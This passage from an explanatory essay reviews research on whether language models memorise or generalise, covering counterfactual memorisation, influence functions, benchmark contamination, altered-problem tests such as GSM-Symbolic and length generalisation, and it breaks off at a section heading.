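This definition misses some of what a model has stored. A longer opening can bring out text that a shorter one doesn't, and a model may give the right continuation a high probability without ranking it first. Later work therefore often measures the probability of the whole continuation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out that most studies still present the opening without the text that surrounded it in training. However, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), lengthening the opening reveals more only where there is more memorisation to find.

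The definition is also too broad, as Morris and colleagues objected, because it includes sums that a model works out from scratch. The test should be whether the model would have got a sum right without having seen it in training.

### Training with and without an item

Counterfactual memorisation measures exactly that. Feldman proposed the measure in 2019 for programs that sort examples into classes, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. For a training item x,

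mem(x) = P(right on x, when trained with x) − P(right on x, when trained without x)

Both probabilities are averages over many models, each trained on a random part of the data. Each model is a "with" case for the items in its part and a "without" case for all the others, so researchers don't have to retrain for each item. For text, Zhang and colleagues replace the probability of being right with the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly.

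Suppose a laboratory trains 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data, so about 100 models have seen any given item and about 300 have not. Invented results can illustrate how the score behaves.

| Item | Right, of 100 trained with it | Right, of 300 trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted telephone number | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ten-digit sum, models that can't add | 60 | 3 | 0.59 |
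| Ten-digit sum, models that can add | 98 | 294 | 0 |
| Famous sentence on thousands of pages | 99 | 297 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. The adding models don't need the line, whereas the famous sentence is still in the training data after one copy is removed. A contaminated test question that appears on a hundred websites would also score close to zero, unless somebody found and removed every copy, including the reworded ones.

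Zhang and colleagues ran the real experiment on two collections of web pages and one of Wikipedia articles, training 400 small models of about 112 million parameters on each. An announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, among the highest in the news collection. A report on share options from a website that fills in the same template every day scored 0.04. Items that were very hard to predict also scored low, because even the models trained on them hadn't learned them.

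Training hundreds of large language models would be far too expensive, so a cheaper approach is to plant test questions in the training data. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, added 50 questions from each of five tests to the training data and kept the rest out. They trained several versions of each model, which differed only in how hard a setting pushed the model towards confident predictions on its training text. As they turned the setting up, accuracy on the planted questions rose for every combination of model and test, while accuracy on the others hardly moved. One would expect this pattern from pure recall, and it differs from the Olmo 3 study, where reworded duplicates improved accuracy on unseen questions. A few dozen exact copies may teach a model less about a test than many variations on its questions do, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

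### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner often can't be accurate without memorising, so a high counterfactual score isn't necessarily a sign of bad learning. He treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few combinations are common, and a long tail of others appear once or twice each. Suppose a learner can't classify a subpopulation reliably until it has seen an example of it.

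In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If one of these accounts for about 1/n of all cases, its label is worth storing, because similar cases will come up again. If it is a freak that will hardly ever recur, storing the label gains nothing. But a single example doesn't reveal which kind it is. A learner therefore has to memorise the freaks as well, or else do badly on cases that are rare but real. Feldman proves a bound:

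expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one the learner gets wrong lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, not fitting these examples adds about seven percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

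The argument holds only when the answer can't be worked out from the rest of the data. This is true of telephone numbers, but not of sums once a learner can add. Memorising a misprinted sum from the training data does only harm. So a high score for a sum suggests that the model hadn't learned to add, but it isn't a fault for a model to score highly on a telephone number.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and 4,000 on portions of a smaller collection, CIFAR-100. About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of pictures at random. The memorised pictures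 were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or odd.

The theory also predicts that particular memorised pictures should help with particular new ones. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training picture helped with a test picture, and most of these test pictures depended strongly on only one training picture. When they removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the whole test fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or pictures from the same set of photographs, which amounts to contamination. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker and typically showed similar objects from different sets.

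This is good evidence for image classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is less clear how far the theory applies beyond the settings where it has been proved. Memorising labels also does damage when many of them are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorising rare items also helps a model combine them in new cases. Either way, a model that has memorised some of its data may still have generalised.

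### Estimating the influence of each document

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result of the with-and-without comparison for a single trained model. Imagine giving one training document slightly more weight and asking how the finished model would change. The influence of document x on a quantity f, such as the log-probability of a given answer, is approximately

influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

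where θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. Reading from the right, −∇L(x, θ) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, records how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction, so its inverse damps any movement that would spoil the model's predictions elsewhere. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts the remaining movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

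For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a recent approximation to study two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled five million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions.

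Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the researchers chose them so that each model got half of them right and half wrong. The other half required simple mathematics of types that each model usually got right. The smaller model worked out expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of the line between two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole response.

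For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. For mathematical questions the figure was 7.4%, even though an answer counted as found when its steps were spread over several documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30% for factual questions and zero for mathematical ones. The answers to factual questions often appeared in Spanish or Portuguese, where an English text search would have missed them.

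The most influential documents for mathematics questions mostly showed how to do the problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope. The same was true for 16 of the questions with the smaller model. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. In contrast, most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. Wikipedia and trivia pages were prominent for facts, while the main sources for mathematics were mathematical text, scientific papers and code. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the mathematics rankings as chance would predict.

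Ruis and colleagues checked that the answers weren't missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but did not rank among the top 500. They conclude that the models generalise from documents that demonstrate a procedure rather than retrieving the answers. This finding is useful because the counting argument does not apply to numbers this small.

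I find the arithmetic part of the evidence weaker than it looks.

Thousands of pages state that 7 − 4 is 3, so no single page would have much influence even on a model that had memorised the fact. The famous sentence scores zero for the same reason. The slope questions mostly avoid this problem, because a particular pair of points is much rarer on the Web than a one-digit subtraction.

Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this unlikely, since the top documents were plainly relevant and the pattern disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The estimates are still rough, because they leave out the later fine-tuning and treat the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. For one mathematical question,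 the top-ranked document was unrelated to the prompt.

Identifying an influential document also doesn't establish how the model used it. A page with a worked slope calculation could have taught the model the method or supplied a template into which the model inserts new numbers. Ruis and colleagues found that the formatting of the steps accounted for some of the similarity between questions. They claim only that models can reason from procedures in this way, and they accept that models sometimes retrieve contaminated answers instead.

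### When the training data are secret

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only test how the models behave. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each MMLU question, told the model which option was right and asked it for the hidden text. Six models from 2024 and 2025 reproduced the text word for word 14.2% of the time on average. Knowing the subject helps little in guessing the exact wording of a wrong answer, so many of these matches probably come from memory.

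Reddy and Karmakar report that a much higher share of questions, 72.5%, showed some sign of memorisation. But that figure also counts partial matches and cases where a model filled in a word missing from the question. Pretraining teaches models to predict words from their context, so they could often fill in a missing word even in a question they had never seen. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, and in a related experiment it got only 29% of four-choice questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memory, but a fault in how the experiment collected the model's answers seems more likely.

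In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried a different substitute for searching the training data on eight open models that write computer code. They changed each problem in small ways that a person would ignore, then increased the changes step by step. They defined a model's sensitivity as the largest drop in its performance from one step to the next. They reasoned that as the wording changes, performance should drop abruptly if the model memorised the answer and gradually if it learned the skill.

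StarCoder scored 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers are known to have included in its training data. Two collections that many researchers suspect of contamination scored low. Defects4J, a set of real bugs in Java programs, scored between 0.2 and 0.4, against 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair, and CVEFixes, a set of repaired security flaws, scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise on these collections. They acknowledge that a high score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem. Low scores are ambiguous too, since a model that already fails the original problem can't do much worse on the altered one, and a model that has seen many variants of a problem in training may solve the altered one from memory.

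## Changing the details of familiar problems

Djiré and colleagues' experiment with altered code is one of many similar tests that anyone with access to a model can run. The researcher takes a problem the model can solve, changes a detail that shouldn't matter to anyone applying the right procedure, and checks whether the score falls. For example, column addition works equally well on 4,736,205,918 + 2,895,471,366 and on the same sum with one digit changed, but a stored answer to the first sum is wrong for the second.

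A drop in performance on the changed problem suggests that the model relied on something specific to the original. It could also mean that the changed problem is harder, that the model misunderstood the change, or that the difference is noise. People, too, do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks.

### New rules for an old task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; not the team that tested Qwen2.5) gave four models 11 tasks, both in their usual form and in "counterfactual" versions, which keep the general method but change a condition that most people take for granted. One task used a version of the programming language Python in which lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0. Another used a chess game that started with the knights and bishops swapped.

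For addition, they changed the base. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve. That is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62. The table shows how often GPT-4 got two-digit sums right when told to think step by step.

| Base | No worked examples (%) | 16 worked examples (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
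|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The researchers used a comprehension check to test whether GPT-4 understood the instruction to work in base 9. They asked it which number follows a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). It was right 90% of the time, so most of its failures at base-9 addition can't have come from misunderstanding the instruction.

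The possibility that base 9 is simply more difficult is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, but this is even more true of base 8, where GPT-4 did much better. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly ever use 9 or 11, so the scores follow how common a base is more closely than how awkward it is. We would expect this if GPT-4's skill at addition came partly from exposure to particular kinds of sums.

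The middle column of the table supports the other side. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 without changing its weights. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied many of the answers. GPT-4 must already have learned something general enough to adapt to a new base, even though it didn't use it reliably without examples.

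Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. Song and colleagues list difficulty with abstract or unfamiliar content among the biases that models share with people. They also report that models tend to stick to a learned pattern when the context calls for another. A solver can know the new rule and still slip back into the old one, as a driver might in a country where traffic keeps to the other side.

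Wu and colleagues expect that people given ample time could do the altered tasks, even if they were slower at first, but they did not test this. A suitable control would be to give people the same problems without a time limit and compare the drop in their performance with the drop in the models'. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages can't be used to judge a current model.

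### New names and numbers

A smaller change keeps a problem's rules and replaces its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They then compared how 25 models scored on the 5,000 variants and on the 100 originals. In another set of questions, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

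| Model | Originals (%) | New names and numbers (%) | With an irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and that models reproduce steps seen in training instead of reasoning. This could explain the results in the middle column for the small models of 2024. But the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini hardly changed, and even o1-preview stayed above 90%.

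Some of the published scores also look wrong. Llama 3 8B got 61% of the originals right and its instruction-tuned version got 74%, yet the table gives both exactly 74.6% on the variants. Several Gemma models show the same coincidence, so it would be unwise to rely on any single row for those families.

### How large a fall has to be

Whether a fall of a few points means anything depends on the number of problems and how the scores were compared. Suppose a model attempts 500 problems, each in its original form and a changed form. It solves 400 in both forms, 40 in neither, 45 only in the original form and 15 only in the changed form. Its score is 89% on the original problems and 83% on the changed ones.

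The 440 problems with the same result in both forms contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the other 60. With b problems solved only in the original form, c only in the changed form, and n pairs in all,

fall = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The fall is 30/500, or 6 points, and the standard error is √58.2/500, or about 1.5 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the change made no difference, the 60 problems should split about evenly, and a 45 to 15 split is as surprising as 45 heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin.

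An analyst who treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would get a standard error of 2.2 points. For a model that scored 53% and 47% with the same 60 disagreements, the unpaired standard error would be 3.2 points, and the fall would no longer look significant. The paired standard error would still be 1.5 points. Pairing helps because a hard problem tends to be hard in both forms, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty.

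Miller recommends using such question-by-question differences in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), along with standard errors that account for clusters of related questions. Fifty variants of one template about a telephone bill are such a cluster. A model that can't work out the bill will probably fail all fifty, so they provide far less information than fifty independent questions.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this can cut the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Asking the unchanged question twice is also a useful control, since some answers would switch from right to wrong even if the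 question stayed the same.

### What survives of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues originally tested whether a model's 50 scores on the variants differed from its score on the originals, treating the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the original score is also uncertain. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that, on their critics' assumptions, the drops in score from originals to variants are not statistically significant.

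They dispute the assumptions, however. They argue that a solver should get every version of a question right or every version wrong, depending on whether it understands the question, so its results shouldn't vary when only the names change. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved. This argument is stronger than the one from average scores, since a model can go from right to wrong on many questions and from wrong to right on as many others without changing its average. But it leaves little room for slips, which real solvers make. In the worked example above, the model fails 45 of the 445 problems it had solved, and repeating the original problems would show how many of those failures are slips.

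Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a method that gives each template its own level of difficulty, which has the same effect as pairing. Only eight models changed significantly. Testing 20 models at the usual threshold would produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

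Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, so that each extra digit adds about one. After they allowed for this total, four of the eight results were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked arithmetic, and found that 98.9% of Gemma 2's written calculations were right on the original test and 98.3% on the variants. Over four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, a quarter of that model's fall.

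Five of the eight models also showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a program to do the arithmetic. So for most of these models, the drop in score is either too small to detect with 100 originals or dependent on the prompt format. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop, and nearly every model in the original study did worse on the variants. But all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so one quirk of those questions, such as having smaller numbers than the variants, could shift every score in the same direction. A test with many more originals, and variants whose numbers match them in length, would settle whether the drop is real.

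The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more, and no statistical correction will remove that effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This is a mistake, but it is debatable whether it shows that a model can't reason. School problems seldom include information that the solver doesn't need, and people generally assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might well take it into account. Other mistakes don't have this excuse. When a question gave today's prices and mentioned that they had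 been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's bill.

The control is to have independent readers discard any added clause that could reasonably affect the answer, and then test people on the remaining problems. Without it, the right-hand column of the table mixes failures of reasoning with reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted, and probably overstates the failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored the added clause. That should have made the convention clear, yet it did not help Llama 3 8B. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to fully explain the errors of small models.

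### Common answers and rare ones

A problem can also change without its procedure becoming any easier or harder. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves each one back. The work is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. McCoy, Yao and colleagues nevertheless predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would do better when the right answer is likely text, because pretraining rewards them for predicting likely text. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

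The reasoning is Bayesian. A solver that decodes imperfectly is left with several candidate answers, and how common each one is helps to decide between them:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the decoding favours the right answer over one rival by nine to one. If both are equally common as text, the right answer gets a probability of 90%. If the rival is a hundred times more common, the right answer gets only 8%. If the decoding is perfect, every rival has a likelihood of zero, so how common it is makes no difference. Sensitivity to how common an answer is is therefore a sign that the model's decoding procedure is unreliable, but not that the model lacks one.

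*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experiments on a range of models confirmed the prediction. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), applied the test to OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. The same trend appeared in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words, although o1 often did better overall than older models.

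The usual objection about difficulty is weaker here, because each letter needs the same treatment in every message. A comparison with people would still be useful, since they would probably show some of this effect too. Someone decoding by hand will notice a slip more easily if the result should be an English sentence. A model that could only recall whole messages would score far below 47% on answers that hardly ever occur in text. The result is consistent with a model that has a decoding procedure, makes errors in it, and fills the gaps with what usually comes next.

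The equivalent test for addition would compare sums that have familiar totals, such as 7,000,000,000, with sums that have arbitrary-looking totals but the same length and number of carries. A model that adds reliably should do equally well on both.

### Taking away the right option

A model may recognise the right option on a multiple-choice test without being able to explain why the others are wrong. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. An association between the question and the wording of its original answer no longer helps, so the model has to reject every other option.

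Accuracy fell for all 16 models, by 10% to 93%, and several large ones did worse than random guessing. A model that had only lost the use of a memorised answer should do about as well as guessing. A model that does worse must favour the wrong options, perhaps because they resemble the missing answer or because "none of the others" is rarely correct on ordinary tests.

The altered question is harder, though. A student who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it from a list without knowing anything about the other cities. If Canberra is removed, the student has to know that each of the others is wrong. A fall in scores could come from this added difficulty or from lost recall, so it is more useful to compare the fall with that on a second set of questions that had never been public. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that models did slightly better on the private questions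 than on MMLU when both were in their original form, but lost more on MMLU when the right option was removed. Removing it makes both sets harder, so the additional loss on MMLU is a better measure of contamination than the whole fall, although the two sets may still differ in how hard their wrong options are to reject.

Models trained for reasoning lost substantially less, and a model's size predicted poorly how much it would lose. Professional translation between English and Spanish made almost no difference, which suggests that what the models had learned was not tied to exact wording.

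### Chess far from known games

The most recent of these experiments moves progressively further from familiar material instead of making a single change. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make the intermediate positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. To make the unfamiliar positions, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board, subject to a few validity rules.

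They asked each model for the best move and counted how often its answer broke the rules of chess. The table gives the share of illegal moves for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Familiar (%) | Intermediate (%) | Unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |

Legality is a useful measure because a bishop moves the same way in every position, even on a scattered board that might call for deeper strategy. The legal moves also got worse as positions became less familiar. In the unfamiliar positions, the legal moves of the GPT models without extended reasoning were no better than moves picked at random.

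Claude's numbers need some caution because Pleiss and colleagues counted badly written moves as illegal. Claude wrote 216 of its answers badly (14.4%), so formatting could account for nearly half of its 456 illegal moves. They report that the findings hold when they read the moves in a second notation. Gemini made hardly any formatting errors, so its result doesn't depend on how those errors were counted.

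The levels also differ in more than familiarity, because a random board may have more checks and pins, which restrict the legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues suggest comparing rare but reachable positions with the same pieces and number of legal moves. They also had no human players for comparison, but they cite evidence that people don't break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions.

The model plays much better when it reasons for longer. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal and at moderate reasoning effort, and scored each move by the advantage it gave away, from 0 for the best move to 1,000 for a blunder or an illegal move. In the unfamiliar positions, the average loss fell from about 850 at minimal effort to 299 at moderate effort. Since every illegal move counts as 1,000, at most 30% of the moves can have been illegal at moderate effort, compared with at least 70% at minimal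 effort.

Pleiss and colleagues stress instead that the proportional improvement was greater in the familiar positions (77% against 65%) and took far fewer tokens. They infer that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, which seems too strong. The games in the training data probably contained none of those scattered boards, so something other than recalled positions must have more than halved the number of illegal moves. Still, an average loss of 299 is roughly equivalent to giving away a knight or bishop on every move, a long way from competent play.

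### When a model does both

Most of these drops in performance are partial, which fits a model that recalls some answers and works out others. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about their title, describing reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. Models that did well on the ordinary versions of the tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to read the mixture off the scores. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share r of the original problems, and can solve any problem by procedure with probability p. Its score on the originals is r + (1 − r)p. If the stored answers are useless on the changed forms, its score there is just p, so

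r = (original score − changed score) / (1 − changed score)

With scores of 89% and 83%, r is 6/17, or about 35%. A model's score could therefore fall by only six points even if it had memorised more than a third of the answers, because it could have worked out most of those anyway. The fall measures how much the score depended on recall, but it is a poor measure of how much the model had memorised.

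Xie and colleagues studied this mixture as it formed in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights, then Ann must be the knight. If she were lying, Bob would be a knight, and his statement would make her one too. If Bob instead says that exactly one of them is a knight, the puzzle looks almost the same, but Ann is now the knave and Bob the knight.

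A program can generate any number of such puzzles, along with slightly changed copies. Xie and colleagues scored memorisation by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its solved puzzles that it got wrong after a small change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles, and still solves 60% of those after the change, scores 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The researchers then trained models further on a fixed set of puzzles. The models came to solve nearly all of these but struggled with slightly altered versions, which by itself would suggest memorisation. But their accuracy on new puzzles also rose during this training, including on puzzles of other difficulty levels. A model can therefore do worse on altered versions of its training puzzles than on the originals while improving at the task as a whole, and only tests on new puzzles show the improvement.

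## Increasing the number of steps a problem needs

Researchers can also create new problems by making familiar ones longer. Column addition works the same way on thirty-digit numbers as on ten-digit ones, so anyone who has learned the procedure can keep using it, whereas someone who relies on stored fragments should run out of them. Success on problems longer than those in training is called length generalisation.

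Failure on longer problems is harder to interpret. A solver with a sound procedure also does worse on them, because each added step is another chance to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, its slips are independent, and it never corrects one. Then

P(all n steps right) = p^n

A solver with 99% accuracy per step completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 30 steps 74% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets the solver handle problems ten times as long. A fall in accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself show that a model never learned the procedure.

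In practice, a model's mistakes aren't independent of each other. The same study gave models the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but writing a chain of thought reduced it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that p^n fits badly on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They blame attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. If its choices are slightly off, the inaccuracies can build up over a long row of similar digits until a wrong token beats the right one. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly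 go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is set so that this curve passes through 37% at 100 steps, it is still at 99% at 30 steps, where independent slips would give 74%. Accumulating noise can therefore produce a long run of near-perfect scores followed by a steep drop.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with three reasoning models' results on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case, until they changed the problem. They report that a different assumption about how the errors combine fitted about as well, so the results are good evidence that errors accumulate but weaker evidence for the mechanism they propose. They also found some signs that models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic, which would be a failure of procedure rather than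 a slip.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, attributed models' failures on longer problems to their reliance on stored patterns. It represented long multiplication as a graph in which each node holds one intermediate value, with arrows leading into it from the values needed to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the 3 to write down, the 6 to carry, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones.

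The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Hoping for grokking, they kept training long after accuracy on the familiar sizes had levelled off, in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000. Accuracy on the larger sizes did not improve.

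To explain the successes, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the partial computations behind each test product had appeared whole in the training data. The counts were much higher for products the model got right. They concluded that the model was matching partial computations it had seen instead of applying the rules. However, this is a correlation, and the partial computations that recur most often may also be the easiest.

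Their inspection of the written working is more persuasive. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. Someone who relied on faulty working would rarely reach the right answer, so these answers probably came at least partly from somewhere else (whether written steps cause the answer at all is a separate question).

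Dziri and colleagues also found that models more often performed a step correctly on values that were already wrong than made a new mistake. They interpret this as an inability to combine steps. But a person who forgets one carry produces the same pattern, because every value that depends on the carry comes out wrong. Their proof that failure becomes almost certain as problems grow covers two cases, assuming independent errors in one and rare recovery from errors in the other. By their own account, the proof applies to any good but imperfect solver, which would include a careful person working on paper.

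### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, applied the length test to reasoning models and brought it to a much wider public. The Apple team used puzzles whose size they could adjust without changing the rules, and wrote a simulator to check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of checkers by sliding them forward or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

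| Puzzle | What sets its size | Fewest moves needed | Where the models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2^n − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | n actor–agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with n | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

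The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, the standard model it was built from. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it, which the paper calls a complete collapse.

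As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought until they neared the point of collapse, then wrote shorter ones even though most of their token allowance was unused. When the prompt included a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. The critic Gary Marcus, writing in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took the paper as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

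### How much of the collapse is compounding

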